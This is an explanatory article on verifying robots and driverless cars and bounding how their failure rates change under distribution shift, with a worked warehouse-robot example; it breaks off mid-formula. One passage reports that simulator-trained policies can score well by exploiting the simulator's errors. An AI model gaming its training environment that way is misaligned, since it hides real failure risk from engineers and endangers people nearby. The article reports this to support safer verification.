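# Distribution shift and error bounds when verified embodied systems move to new environments

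## What does it mean to verify a robot or a driverless car, and what does the proof assume?

An embodied system is a controller, often a learned one, together with the physical machine it drives. Examples include warehouse robots, surgical arms, delivery drones and driverless cars. Before such a machine works near people, engineers try to verify that it will not hurt them. They do much of this work away from the place where the machine will run. They model the machine and its surroundings, establish a property of the two models together, and apply the result to the real machine. The result holds only as far as the models match reality. If they match badly, or if the machine moves to a place the models don't describe, it may fail more often than the verified failure rate suggests.

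The machine runs in a loop. Sensors measure its state, a computer called the controller chooses an action, motors and brakes carry it out, and the sensors measure again. The policy is the rule the controller uses to choose actions from the sensor measurements. It can be a line of algebra or a neural network with millions of parameters.

### Scenarios and the failure rate

A scenario is one complete run of events. For example, a robot leaves its charging dock, brakes when a worker steps out from behind a rack, continues once the worker has walked on, and delivers its load. Some scenarios happen every few minutes and others once in ten years, and the scenario distribution gives each one its probability. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) writes this distribution as $P(x;\phi,\pi)$, where $x$ is a scenario, $\phi$ is the behavior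 of the machine, including its policy, and $\pi$ is the behavior of its surroundings. In reinforcement learning, $\pi$ usually means the policy, but here the policy is part of $\phi$.

Let $f(x)=1$ if scenario $x$ ends in a safety failure and $f(x)=0$ if it doesn't. The failure rate is then the average of $f$ over the scenario distribution:

$$\text{failure rate} = E_{P(x;\phi,\pi)}[f(x)]$$

He and colleagues call this quantity residual risk. The distribution depends on both $\phi$ and $\pi$, so a change in either can change the failure rate. The two are not fully separate, because a robot affects the people around it, though not the weather. For example, workers who learn that a robot always stops may start walking in front of it. For variables that the robot can influence, He and colleagues propose assuming the worst behaviour that law and domain knowledge allow.

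A system can meet an error limit on average while exceeding it for one group of people. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a train whose detector may fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 100 million encounters. Suppose the detector misses people with light skin once in 10 billion encounters and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million and the train passes, although people with dark skin face nearly all of the risk. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately.

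### The operational design domain

A system is verified and approved only for a stated set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic), called its operational design domain, or ODD. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the usual definition, which comes from SAE J3016, an engineering standard for driving automation. The EU's approval law for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), defines it in nearly the same words.

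Operational design domains (ODDs) also apply off the road. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a format, ASAM OpenODD, that sorts conditions into scenery, environment (which includes lighting) and dynamic objects such as vehicles and pedestrians. The format also requires the writer to choose whether conditions the document leaves out are excluded (a restrictive definition) or included (a permissive one). If a warehouse robot's ODD doesn't mention wet floors, for example, the robot is approved to drive on them only under a permissive definition.

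An ODD defines a set of conditions but does not specify how often each one occurs. Wiesbrock illustrates the problem with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%, although both test the same classifier correctly. With cats and dogs in the proportion found in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock therefore attaches a probability to every class of situation in the ODD and draws test cases accordingly. Because these probabilities can differ between sites, the same robot can have different failure rates in two warehouses inside the same ODD.

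### Three results that share one name

Verification can mean a proof that no scenario in a stated set fails, that is, $f(x)=0$ for every $x$ in the set. This is the classical aim of formal verification, in which engineers prove properties of a mathematical model. The proof needs no probabilities, but the model of the machine must be right in every respect on which the argument relies. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues point out in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that these models tend to be idealised. A common assumption is that the control software finishes each computation on time, but a real processor with too many tasks sometimes finishes late. The stated set must also contain every scenario that the machine will actually meet. If a proof covers people who walk at up to two metres per second and somebody runs faster than that, the theorem is still true but doesn't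 cover that case.

These proofs are also hard to produce for complicated machines. The computation grows very quickly with the size of the system. A model loose enough to cover every odd case also covers many impossible ones, so the proof can fail even when the machine is safe. He and his colleagues know of no driverless car that anyone has proved crash-free on real roads.

They argue for a weaker target, a proof that the failure rate is below a threshold $\theta$. The system may then fail in some scenarios, provided that they are rare enough. They cite as example thresholds $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for aircraft and $10^{-4}$ per item for robots that handle goods. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the residual risk within the ODD, and a footnote gives $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. With the weaker target, the probabilities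 have to be right, or the prover has to bound their error. Even if the list of scenarios is complete, the guarantee can fail because one dangerous scenario is ten times as common as the model assumes. Dangerous scenarios usually have the least data, which makes their probabilities hard to estimate. I would not call the weaker target easy, but statistics can at least address this problem.

A test campaign with a confidence statement is the most modest of the three results, and the most common. Engineers draw $n$ scenarios at random, run them and count the failures:

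$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim P(x;\hat\phi,\hat\pi)$$

The hats mark the simulator's versions of the machine and its surroundings. This works even if nobody understands the policy. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, designed their test procedure for buyers who can only send observations to a vendor's policy and receive actions back. But the count describes only the distribution that produced the samples, so it supports a claim such as "the simulated robot fails in fewer than 0.1% of simulated runs". To make the same claim about the real robot, someone has to show that the hatted quantities equal the real ones, or bound the difference. Testing the real machine in its real surroundings removes the difference, but it takes time and money and can be dangerous.

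A proof about the failure rate may use the same samples, but it also bounds the gap between model and reality, which He and colleagues split into separate errors.

The global rules that a UN vehicle forum approved in June 2026 require manufacturers of driverless vehicles to combine evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

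### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that $N$ independent runs produce no failure. If the true failure rate were $e$, the probability of such a clean record would be $(1-e)^N$, and for any higher rate it would be smaller still. So a clean record supports the claim that the failure rate is below $e$ with confidence

$$1-(1-e)^N$$

Confidence here is the probability that a bound computed from random samples is correct. With $N=3{,}000$ and $e=0.001$, $(1-e)^N$ is just under 0.05, so 3,000 clean runs support a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. At that confidence, the bound is roughly $3/N$. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives bounds for the small numbers of trials common in robotics: 20 clean trials show only that the failure rate is below 13.9%, and 50 show that it is below 5.8%.

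The same arithmetic explains why plain testing is impractical for the strictest thresholds. A goods-handling robot must handle about 30,000 items without a failure to support a threshold of $10^{-4}$. To support $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, a fleet would need some 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 years of continuous driving by one vehicle.

GS and colleagues stress that the threshold and the confidence level are different choices. The threshold sets how much danger is acceptable, and the confidence level sets the acceptable risk of being misled by luck. Raising the confidence level does not correct errors in the simulator.

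The rule also requires every run to be drawn independently from the same distribution. GS and colleagues therefore reset their simulator to a fresh random state before each run. Physical trials are harder to keep independent, and *Physical AI* warns that shared setups, shared operators or continuous operation can link them. In an extreme case, a team collects 3,000 clean runs over 30 shifts, and the conditions within each shift fully decide the outcome. The team then has only 30 independent results, so the bound at 95% confidence is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

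### A warehouse robot changes sites

To see what happens to such a bound after a move, suppose a company builds a simulator of its warehouse at site A. It runs its robot in the simulator 10,000 times and records 4 collisions. The robot's failure rate must be below 0.2%.

The observed rate is 0.04%. Because there were failures, the zero-failure formula does not apply, so the company uses its generalisation, the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the failure rate at which 4 or fewer collisions in 10,000 runs would have only a 5% probability. The bound is about 0.092%, less than half the allowed rate. Even at 99.9% confidence it is only about 0.15%, so the robot passes comfortably on the evidence from the simulator.

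The company then moves the robot to site B, where the floors, lighting and foot traffic are different. This is a distribution shift, which means that the scenario distribution used in verification differs from the one met in deployment. A shift can occur when a robot moves from the simulator to reality, where sensors are noisy and wheels slip in ways that the simulator left out, or when it moves from one real site to another. This robot has done both. A perfect simulator of site A would remove the difference between simulation and reality there, but not the difference between site A and site B.

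How much a shift matters depends on what changes. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of a simulated task in which a robot had to reach a goal while staying within a safety budget. One policy, trained with penalties for unsafe behaviour, exceeded the budget in 2.1% of episodes. When they added random noise of intensity 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the policy's observations, that share rose to 11.2%. The same amount of noise on its actions raised it only to 2.2%. The original test result did not indicate which disturbance would be harmful. Random noise is, however, a crude substitute for conditions in a real building, where glare may blind a camera in the same corner every afternoon.

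The law already covers machines tied to a site. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) applies to automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself within a limited area, and requires the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. A rule of this kind could still miss a shift. If the warehouse robot's ODD is "indoor warehouse, level floor, artificial light, pedestrians present", site B also meets it, so moving the robot there doesn't change the ODD.

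The distribution can shift even when the system stays in the same place. In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) list worn sensors and changing human behaviour among the factors that can break design-time assumptions during operation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) states more generally that evidence for one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change. The warehouse robot's 0.092% bound still holds for the simulated site A. Site B may be safer or far more dangerous, and the 10,000 runs alone cannot show which.

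## How does a change of environment split into separate errors?

A failure rate measured in a simulator can be wrong for three reasons. The test runs may have been lucky, the real machine may act differently from its model, and the real surroundings may differ from the simulated ones. He and colleagues derive a formula that gives each error its own term. When a robot moves to a new environment, the formula separates the errors that existed before the move from the one that the move adds.

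### Deriving the three terms

Write $r(\phi,\pi)$ for the failure rate of machine $\phi$ in surroundings $\pi$. As an integral over scenarios, it is

$$r(\phi,\pi)=\int f(x)\,p(x;\phi,\pi)\,dx$$

where $p$ is the probability density of scenario $x$. The integral adds up the probability of every scenario that ends in a failure, where $f(x)=1$.

The engineers want $r(\phi,\pi)$. What they have is the observed rate $\hat r=\frac{1}{n}\sum f(x_i)$, from $n$ runs of the modelled machine $\hat\phi$ in the modelled surroundings $\hat\pi$. The derivation gets from one to the other by replacing one thing at a time. It starts by adding and subtracting the failure rate of the real machine in the modelled surroundings:

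$$r(\phi,\pi)=r(\phi,\hat\pi)+\big[r(\phi,\pi)-r(\phi,\hat\pi)\big]$$

The bracket is the environment gap. The same step for the machine gives

$$r(\phi,\hat\pi)=r(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)+\big[r(\phi,\hat\pi)-r(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)\big]$$

and this bracket is the behaviour gap. What remains, $r(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)$, is the simulator's own failure rate, which differs from the observed rate only because the number of runs is finite. Altogether:

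$$r(\phi,\pi)=\hat r+\underbrace{\big[r(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)-\hat r\big]}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{\big[r(\phi,\hat\pi)-r(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{behaviour gap}}+\underbrace{\big[r(\phi,\pi)-r(\phi,\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{environment gap}}$$

This equation is exact, and any of the brackets can be negative. He and colleagues replace each one by its absolute value, which never makes the right-hand side smaller. If the observed rate plus the three absolute errors is below the threshold $\theta$, the true failure rate is also below $\theta$. This is their Theorem 1, except that they state it for the scenarios outside a region already proved safe.

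The absolute values make the condition stricter than necessary. If a simulator makes the robot's brakes too weak and puts too few people around it, the two errors partly cancel, but the theorem counts both in full. Engineers who only need an upper limit on danger can use the signed version and count a gap as zero if they can show it is negative.

### What causes each error

Sampling error comes from chance, and it is the only one of the three errors that shrinks when engineers add simulated runs. The central limit theorem is the straightforward way to bound it, according to He and colleagues. Under the theorem, the average of many independent runs approximately follows a bell curve centered on the true value. For the warehouse robot, this approximation gives an upper limit of 0.073% at 95% confidence, which is lower than the exact limit of 0.092% because the bell curve fits badly when there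 are so few failures.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) catalogues many physical causes of the behaviour gap. Motor torque depends on battery voltage, which falls under load and as the battery ages. Simulators rarely model this, so a real robot may have less torque than the simulated one. Real motors also respond with a lag, gears wear, and heat affects motors and sensors. Small timing errors between sensors are another cause, because they can match a measurement to the wrong position of the robot (*Physical AI*). If the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, a 50-millisecond error misplaces an obstacle by 7.5 centimetres.

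Aljalbout and colleagues note that a policy trained in a simulator can score well by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Training then favours policies for which the simulator is too optimistic, so we can't assume that such errors make it too pessimistic equally often. They also point out that a policy can work in reality despite an imperfect simulator if it is robust to the differences. The behaviour gap is a difference between failure rates, so a crude model of the motors may still produce a small gap.

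The environment gap can be large even when the simulated surroundings look right. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes simulated traffic in which drivers behave realistically but dangerous events may occur at the wrong rate, because recordings of ordinary driving contain so few of them. Its method therefore scales the probability of each type of human error until the simulation agrees better with crash records. This assumes that the crash rate from a given error is proportional to how often people make that error, which the authors call a simplifying but necessary assumption.

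### Adding a second site

He and colleagues put every change in the surroundings into the environment gap. For a robot tested in a simulator of site A and then moved to site B, it helps to repeat the add-and-subtract step with the real site A in the middle. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the real surroundings at the two sites and $\hat\pi_A$ is the simulator's version of site A, the environment gap is

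$$r(\phi,\pi_B)-r(\phi,\hat\pi_A)=\underbrace{\big[r(\phi,\pi_A)-r(\phi,\hat\pi_A)\big]}_{\text{error of the site A model}}+\underbrace{\big[r(\phi,\pi_B)-r(\phi,\pi_A)\big]}_{\text{difference between the sites}}$$

The error of the site A model existed before the move, and a company with years of operation at site A may already know roughly how large it is. The move adds the difference between the sites. The company could avoid this split by building a simulator of site B, but it would then need to do new runs in that simulator and estimate how well it matches site B.

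Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a similar difference. Their example is a driverless car that stays in one city but meets rain, darkness and glare more or less often as winter turns to summer. They object that engineers tend to either reuse all the old evidence or throw it all away.

In their alternative, an assessor states how confident they are that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, which in the formula means that the difference between the sites is zero or negative. The method then computes the lowest confidence in the safety claim consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. In their numerical example, the assessor is 90% confident because adverse scenarios fall from 14% of the total in winter to 9% in summer. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.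 The 90% is also a judgement, because fewer adverse scenarios do not guarantee fewer failures if the remaining ones are harder for the car.

### How much error the warehouse robot can afford

The warehouse robot is allowed a collision rate of 0.2%. The observed rate accounts for 0.04 percentage points of that, and sampling error at 95% confidence accounts for another 0.052. This leaves about 0.11 percentage points, or 11 extra collisions per 10,000 runs, for the behaviour gap and the environment gap together. That margin must cover the effects of weak batteries, badly modelled workers at site A and everything that is different about site B.

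Suppose that physical tests limit the behaviour gap to 0.03 points and the error of the site A model to 0.02 points. That leaves at most 0.058 points for the difference between the sites. Suppose also that all four simulated collisions happened when a worker stepped out from a blind corner, and that such encounters are two and a half times as common at site B. The failure rate then rises by about 0.06 points, even if we assume the observed rate is the true rate. This exceeds the allowance, although the robot handles each encounter as well as before.

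More simulation would help only a little. With 40,000 runs and 16 collisions, the upper limit would fall from 0.092% to 0.061%. With unlimited runs at the same collision rate, it would fall to 0.04%, leaving at most 0.16 percentage points for the two gaps combined.

If the company estimates all three errors from samples, and each limit holds with 95% confidence, then in general it can guarantee only 85% confidence that all three hold together, because the chances of being wrong can add up. To keep 95% overall, it could require 98.3% for each limit. The limit from the simulator runs would then rise to about 0.11%, leaving 0.09 percentage points for the gaps.

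### What a proved region buys

Formal proofs can reduce the amount of testing needed. If engineers prove that the system is safe in a set of scenarios, called a proved region and written $\Omega$, only scenarios outside $\Omega$ contribute to the failure rate. He and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that separating out such a region reduces the overall error.

Their proof shows that the whole reduction is in the sampling error. Let $1/\alpha$ be the probability that a scenario falls outside the region. If the engineers draw all $n$ test runs from outside, the runs are worth as much as $\alpha n$ ordinary ones, because the ordinary runs inside the region would all have ended safely anyway. The typical sampling error falls by a factor of about $\sqrt\alpha$. (The proof treats the larger sample as always having the smaller error, which isn't quite right, since a small sample can be lucky.)

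Leaving the scenarios inside the region out of the integrals does not change the behaviour gap or the environment gap, because those scenarios contribute zero to both. It does save the engineers work, since they no longer need a detailed model of how probable each of those scenarios is.

Suppose the proof covers 90% of the warehouse scenarios at site A, so $\alpha=10$. The company draws all 10,000 runs from the other 10%, and 40 end in a collision. The upper limit on the failure rate outside the region is then about 0.52%. Multiplying this by the 10% probability of being outside the region gives an overall limit of 0.052%, compared with 0.092% before. The allowance for the two gaps grows from 0.11 to 0.15 points.

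He and colleagues multiply by the weight $1/\alpha$ only in their proof of Theorem 2, while Theorem 1 as printed takes a plain average over runs outside the region. The inequality still holds without the weight, but its sampling-error term no longer shrinks to zero as the number of runs grows. In the warehouse, if the true rate outside the region were 0.4%, that term would settle at 0.36 percentage points and the robot could never pass.

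The weight $\alpha$ can also change with the site, but the proof of Theorem 2 assumes that it is about the same in the model as in reality. If 40% of scenarios at site B fall outside the region, a limit of 0.52% there becomes 0.21% overall, which exceeds the requirement.

A worse problem arises if the safety proof itself fails at site B. Suppose the proof assumes the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so that from 1.5 metres per second it stops within 0.56 metres. If the smoother floor at site B allows only half that braking, the robot needs about 1.1 metres, and it could hit a worker who steps out 0.8 metres ahead and would have been safe at site A. Theorem 1 does not count these collisions because all its terms cover only scenarios outside the region. If 0.2% of the scenarios inside the region now fail, and the region still covers 90% of all scenarios, the true failure rate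 is 0.18 percentage points higher than the calculated rate.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 is a triangle inequality. The distance between two numbers is at most the sum of the steps on any route between them. This holds for any robot at any site, including one that crashes on every run, so the theorem alone doesn't determine how large a gap is. Computing the environment gap exactly would require $r(\phi,\pi)$, the failure rate the engineers wanted to find. The decomposition is still useful because a team that tests brakes and a team that counts pedestrians can each work on a different term.

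The sizes of the terms also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose that the real robot brakes less well than its model, which matters little where few workers step out in front of it and a lot where many do. The failure rates might be:

| | Modelled surroundings | Real surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled robot | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| Real robot | 0.06% | 0.16% |

In the order that He and colleagues use, the behaviour gap is 0.02 points and the environment gap is 0.10. If we move from model to reality by changing the surroundings first and the robot second, the environment gap is 0.04 and the behaviour gap is 0.08. The two gaps add up to the correct total of 0.12 in either order.

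The company can underestimate the failure rate if it mixes the two. It may find it easiest to compare the real robot with its model in a test hall built to match the simulator, and to compare the environments by running the modelled robot in two simulators. It would then measure gaps of 0.02 and 0.04 and predict a failure rate of 0.10%, when the true rate is 0.16%. To use Theorem 1 correctly, it has to estimate the environment gap for the real robot.

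To explain why a prediction model does worse in a new environment, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, address the same dependence on order by averaging each factor's contribution over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint outcome among the players. Here it would assign 0.05 points to the robot and 0.07 to the surroundings. They show that two different causes can produce exactly the same change in performance, so the method requires knowing which variables influence which. It also needs data from both environments. It can help a company decide what to fix after a move, but it does not provide an error bound beforehand.

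In practice, robots and people affect each other. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of a Waymo driverless car with 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of another human driver, all from the same set of recordings. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres ahead of human drivers, and the difference was still about 1.7 metres when they matched the cases by speed. This is a reason to doubt the suggestion by He et al. that engineers can model the surrounding traffic from recordings of ordinary driving, with parameters that do not depend on the driverless car.

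They conclude that traffic simulators calibrated only on human drivers underestimate how often people cut in closely ahead of driverless cars and how severe these cut-ins are. But the evidence on severity is mixed. Gaps under 10 metres were more common ahead of the Waymo car (68% against 52%), but gaps under 5 metres were less common (9% against 14%). So the model of the surroundings is wrong, but the real failure rate may not be higher.

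A change in the car's policy can have a similar effect. In the driving-simulator study *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro et al., 2026), people drove differently depending on whether the driverless car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. A software update that makes a car more assertive may therefore also change how surrounding traffic behaves.

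Finally, the formula uses the same $f$ everywhere, so it assumes that failure is defined the same way in the simulator and at the real site, which may not be true. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a simulator can end a run using information that a real robot does not have, such as an exact record of every collision. Two sites can also have different rules. Suppose that site A counts only collisions, while site B also counts passing within ten centimetres of a person, and that 15 of the 10,000 simulated runs contained such a near miss without a collision. Under site B's rules, the count rises from 4 to 19 and the 95% upper limit from 0.092% to 0.28%, so the robot fails the requirement before it has been moved. If the simulator kept detailed logs, the company can correct the count by rescoring the old runs under site B's rules.

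### Keeping the errors under control

To estimate the environment gap, He and colleagues propose using the density ratio $w(x)$, which is how many times more probable a scenario is in the real surroundings than in the modelled ones. The gap then becomes

$$\left|\int f(x)\,\big(w(x)-1\big)\,p(x;\phi,\hat\pi)\,dx\right|$$

Zhang and colleagues estimate such a ratio by training a classifier to guess which environment a data point came from. If the classifier is trained on equally many points from each environment and gives three-to-one odds that a point is from the new one, points like it are about three times as common there as in the old one. This method requires data from the new environment, which are scarcest for dangerous scenarios, where the ratio matters most. If the model assigns zero probability to something that happens, the ratio is not finite.

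For the behaviour gap, they recommend testing the real machine where practical. If testing is impractical, engineers can trace the gap to its sources in perception, decision-making and control, and correct the model where simulated and real runs differ most.

Both errors can grow again once the system is in use. When the surroundings change, He and colleagues would refit the environment model on new data. They expect to need this rarely, because most environmental variables stay stable for long periods. That may be reasonable for a robot that stays in one warehouse, although the winter-to-summer example suggests that some important variables change within months. It doesn't hold for a robot that moves to a new site, because everything can change in a day. The data for refitting must come from the new site, so either somebody collects them before the robot starts work there, or the robot collects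 them while its failure rate is still unknown.

Software updates are harder because a single update can change the policy so much that the old model of the machine is useless. He and colleagues conclude that engineers must verify the system again after every update. They suggest speeding this up with importance sampling, in which testers run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in practice and then correct for this in the calculation. But as far as they know, nobody has yet put an effective solution for updates into practice. A company that moves its robot to site B may well retrain it on data from there at the same time. The original 10,000 runs would then have tested a different policy in different surroundings.

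## How much can the failure rate rise when the mix of scenarios changes?

Suppose that the company moves its robot to site B without retraining it. Any given scenario then ends the same way at both sites, and only the probabilities of the scenarios differ. If $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ are the two probability densities and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two failure rates, then

$$r_B-r_A=\int f(x)\,\big(p_B(x)-p_A(x)\big)\,dx$$

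The company rarely knows both densities. At best it knows that the two distributions are close, so it needs a rule that turns a limit on the distance between them into a limit on $r_B$. Four such rules are common, and the limits they give for the same shift can differ by a factor of ten or more. The examples below start from the simulator's upper limit of 0.092% and ignore the other errors that count toward the robot's 0.2% allowance.

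### Four measures of a shift

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. "The robot fails" is one such event, so its probability cannot change by more than this distance:

$$r_B\le r_A+\mathrm{TV}(P_A,P_B)$$

A total variation distance of 0.01 therefore allows a failure rate of up to about 1.1%, twelve times the starting rate. No tighter bound is possible without further information. Suppose site B is exactly like site A, except that in 1% of scenarios a forklift that the robot cannot detect drives into it. The distance is then 0.01, and the failure rate rises to about 1.1%.

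The density ratio $w(x)=p_B(x)/p_A(x)$ gives a multiplicative bound. If no scenario is more than $M$ times as probable at site B as at site A, then

$$r_B=\int f(x)\,w(x)\,p_A(x)\,dx\le M\,r_A$$

The failure rate could reach about 0.18% with a cap of 2 and about 0.28% with a cap of 3. The robot passes only if the cap is 2.17 or lower.

Chi-squared divergence averages the squared distance of the ratio from 1:

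$$\chi^2=\int \big(w(x)-1\big)^2\,p_A(x)\,dx$$

To get a bound from it, note that $w-1$ averages to zero at site A. We can therefore subtract the constant $r_A$ from $f$ without changing the result:

$$r_B-r_A=\int \big(f(x)-r_A\big)\big(w(x)-1\big)\,p_A(x)\,dx$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Since $f$ is 0 or 1 with average $r_A$, the mean square of $f-r_A$ is $r_A(1-r_A)$, and so

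$$r_B\le r_A+\sqrt{\chi^2\,r_A(1-r_A)}$$

If the divergence is 0.01, the failure rate can rise by at most 0.303 percentage points, to about 0.395%. It reaches this limit if every failing scenario becomes 4.3 times as common and all the safe ones become slightly rarer.

Wasserstein distance measures how far scenarios have to move. Picture the site A distribution as a pile of sand that somebody reshapes into the site B distribution. The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the smallest average distance that the sand must travel. To use it, engineers need a cost $g$ with a Lipschitz bound $L$, which means that moving a scenario by a distance $d$ changes its cost by at most $Ld$. The average cost then satisfies

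$$E_B[g]\le E_A[g]+L\,W$$

The failure indicator $f$ cannot serve as the cost because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment of contact. Engineers can instead use a cost that is 1 for a collision and falls steadily as the miss distance between robot and worker grows, reaching 0 at half a metre. This cost is never below $f$, so its average is an upper limit on the failure rate.

Suppose the clearance changes by at most one metre for every metre a worker's starting point moves. The cost then changes by at most 2 per metre. If workers at site B step out one centimetre closer on average, the average cost can rise by as much as 0.02, or 2 percentage points, which is ten times the robot's whole allowance. The bound is this loose because it has to cover the case where 2% of workers step out half a metre closer and the others don't move at all.

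A limit on the largest change in clearance is more useful here. If no scenario's clearance changes by more than 10 centimetres, every collision at site B corresponds to a run at site A with a clearance below 10 centimetres. The earlier example had 19 such runs in 10,000, including the 4 collisions, which gave an upper limit of 0.28% on their rate. The same limit then applies to the failure rate at site B.

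Both versions require a Lipschitz bound for the whole machine, including its policy. A tiny change in the image can make a neural network miss a worker, so $L$ may be very large. *CalPro* (2026), a paper on predicting protein structures, calls guarantees of this type vacuous for deep networks.

### Rare failures and new scenarios

An additive bound is of little use for rare failures because it doesn't depend on where the change occurs. A total variation distance of 0.01 between two warehouses is small, but the robot's failures make up less than a thousandth of all scenarios, so a change in 1% of scenarios could contain more failures than site A produced. To keep the bound below 0.2%, the company would need a distance of at most 0.00108. For a threshold of $10^{-7}$, the distance would have to be below $10^{-7}$.

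The chi-squared bound also weakens as failures become rarer, though more slowly. With a divergence of 0.01 and a starting failure rate of $10^{-7}$, the rate could still rise about 300-fold. Under a density-ratio cap of 2, it can at most double, however rare the failures are.

The density ratio does not always give the best bound. The table applies the three bounds to three possible differences between the sites. The last column gives the highest failure rate that each difference could actually cause, which occurs when the failures lie in the scenarios that become more common.

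| Change from site A to site B | Total variation bound | Chi-squared bound | Density-ratio bound | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-corner encounters rise from 1% to 2.5% of scenarios | 1.59% | 0.55% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| One kind of scenario rises from one in a million to one in a thousand | 0.19% | 3.1% | 92% | 0.19% |
| Walking speed, which follows a bell curve, rises by a tenth of its standard deviation | 4.1% | 0.40% | none | 0.13% |

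The density ratio has no cap in the last case because it keeps growing as walkers get faster. Rényi divergences handle such cases better. For any order $s>1$, they give the bound

$$r_B\le \Big(E_A\big[w^s\big]\Big)^{1/s}\,r_A^{\,1-1/s}$$

As $s$ grows, the exponent on $r_A$ approaches 1, so the bound becomes nearly proportional to the starting rate. At infinite order, it equals the density-ratio bound. In the walking-speed example, order 37 gives a bound of 0.133%, close to the true maximum of 0.129%.

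*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) developed bounds of this kind for rare events under modelling errors. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) recommends them when the uncertainty is about the tails of a distribution. But high-order divergences depend on the scenarios whose probability grows most, and that growth is hard to estimate. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) notes that the upper bound on the failure probability becomes a trivial 1 when the true model is too far from the reference model.

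The density ratio is infinite for any scenario $x$ that can occur at the new site B but not at the old site A ($p_A(x)=0$ and $p_B(x)>0$). If such scenarios have positive probability at site B, the chi-squared divergence and every Rényi divergence of order above 1 are also infinite. Reweighting site A's records can't show how the robot behaves in situations they don't contain.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly et al., 2020) shows that a small change in starting conditions can make a formally verified controller fail. The controller is a neural network that drives a simulated car up a hill. Other researchers had formally proved that it reaches its target score from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues instead gave the car a random starting velocity with a standard deviation of 0.01.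 In 50 million simulated runs, the controller failed about 1.6 times per 100,000.

Almost all the new runs had probability zero under the old conditions, because the starting velocity was no longer exactly zero. The total variation distance is therefore 1 and the density ratio is infinite, so neither gives a useful limit on the failure rate. The Wasserstein distance is small, but the region of failing starts has a very irregular shape, so a useful Lipschitz cost function is hard to find.

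The company can combine two of the bounds to allow for some new scenarios. It counts every scenario with a ratio above $M$ as a failure and applies the cap to the others:

$$r_B\le M\,r_A+P_B\big(w(x)>M\big)$$

With $M=2$, the known scenarios use 0.184 percentage points of the 0.2% allowance. That leaves 0.016 points, so about one scenario in 6,000 at site B can be new or more than twice as common as before. The company still has to show that such scenarios are this rare.

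### Comparing costs instead of scenarios

A full scenario includes the path of every person and the light on every floor tile. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) assign a single cost to each run and compare the distributions of costs instead of full scenarios. Their method needs no equations for the robot and works for any policy, as long as the simulated runs are independent. If the simulator matches reality, their limit on the failure probability is the same Clopper–Pearson bound that gave 0.092% for the warehouse robot.

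For a mismatch, they use the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Let $F(c)$ be the probability that a run costs at most $c$. The distance is

$$\sup_c\,\big[F_{\text{sim}}(c)-F_{\text{real}}(c)\big]$$

The distance is the largest drop, across all cost limits, in the share of runs that stay within the limit when moving from the simulated robot to the real one. If runs that exceed the limit become rarer for every limit, the distance is zero, because that shift does no harm. When a failure costs 1 and a success costs 0, the distance is the rise in the failure rate.

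Vincent and colleagues then choose a tolerance $t$ for this distance. After $k$ failures in $n$ simulated runs, the corrected limit at confidence $1-\delta$ is

$$\bar r(t)=\max\big\{r:\ \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\,r-t)\le k]\ge\delta\big\}$$

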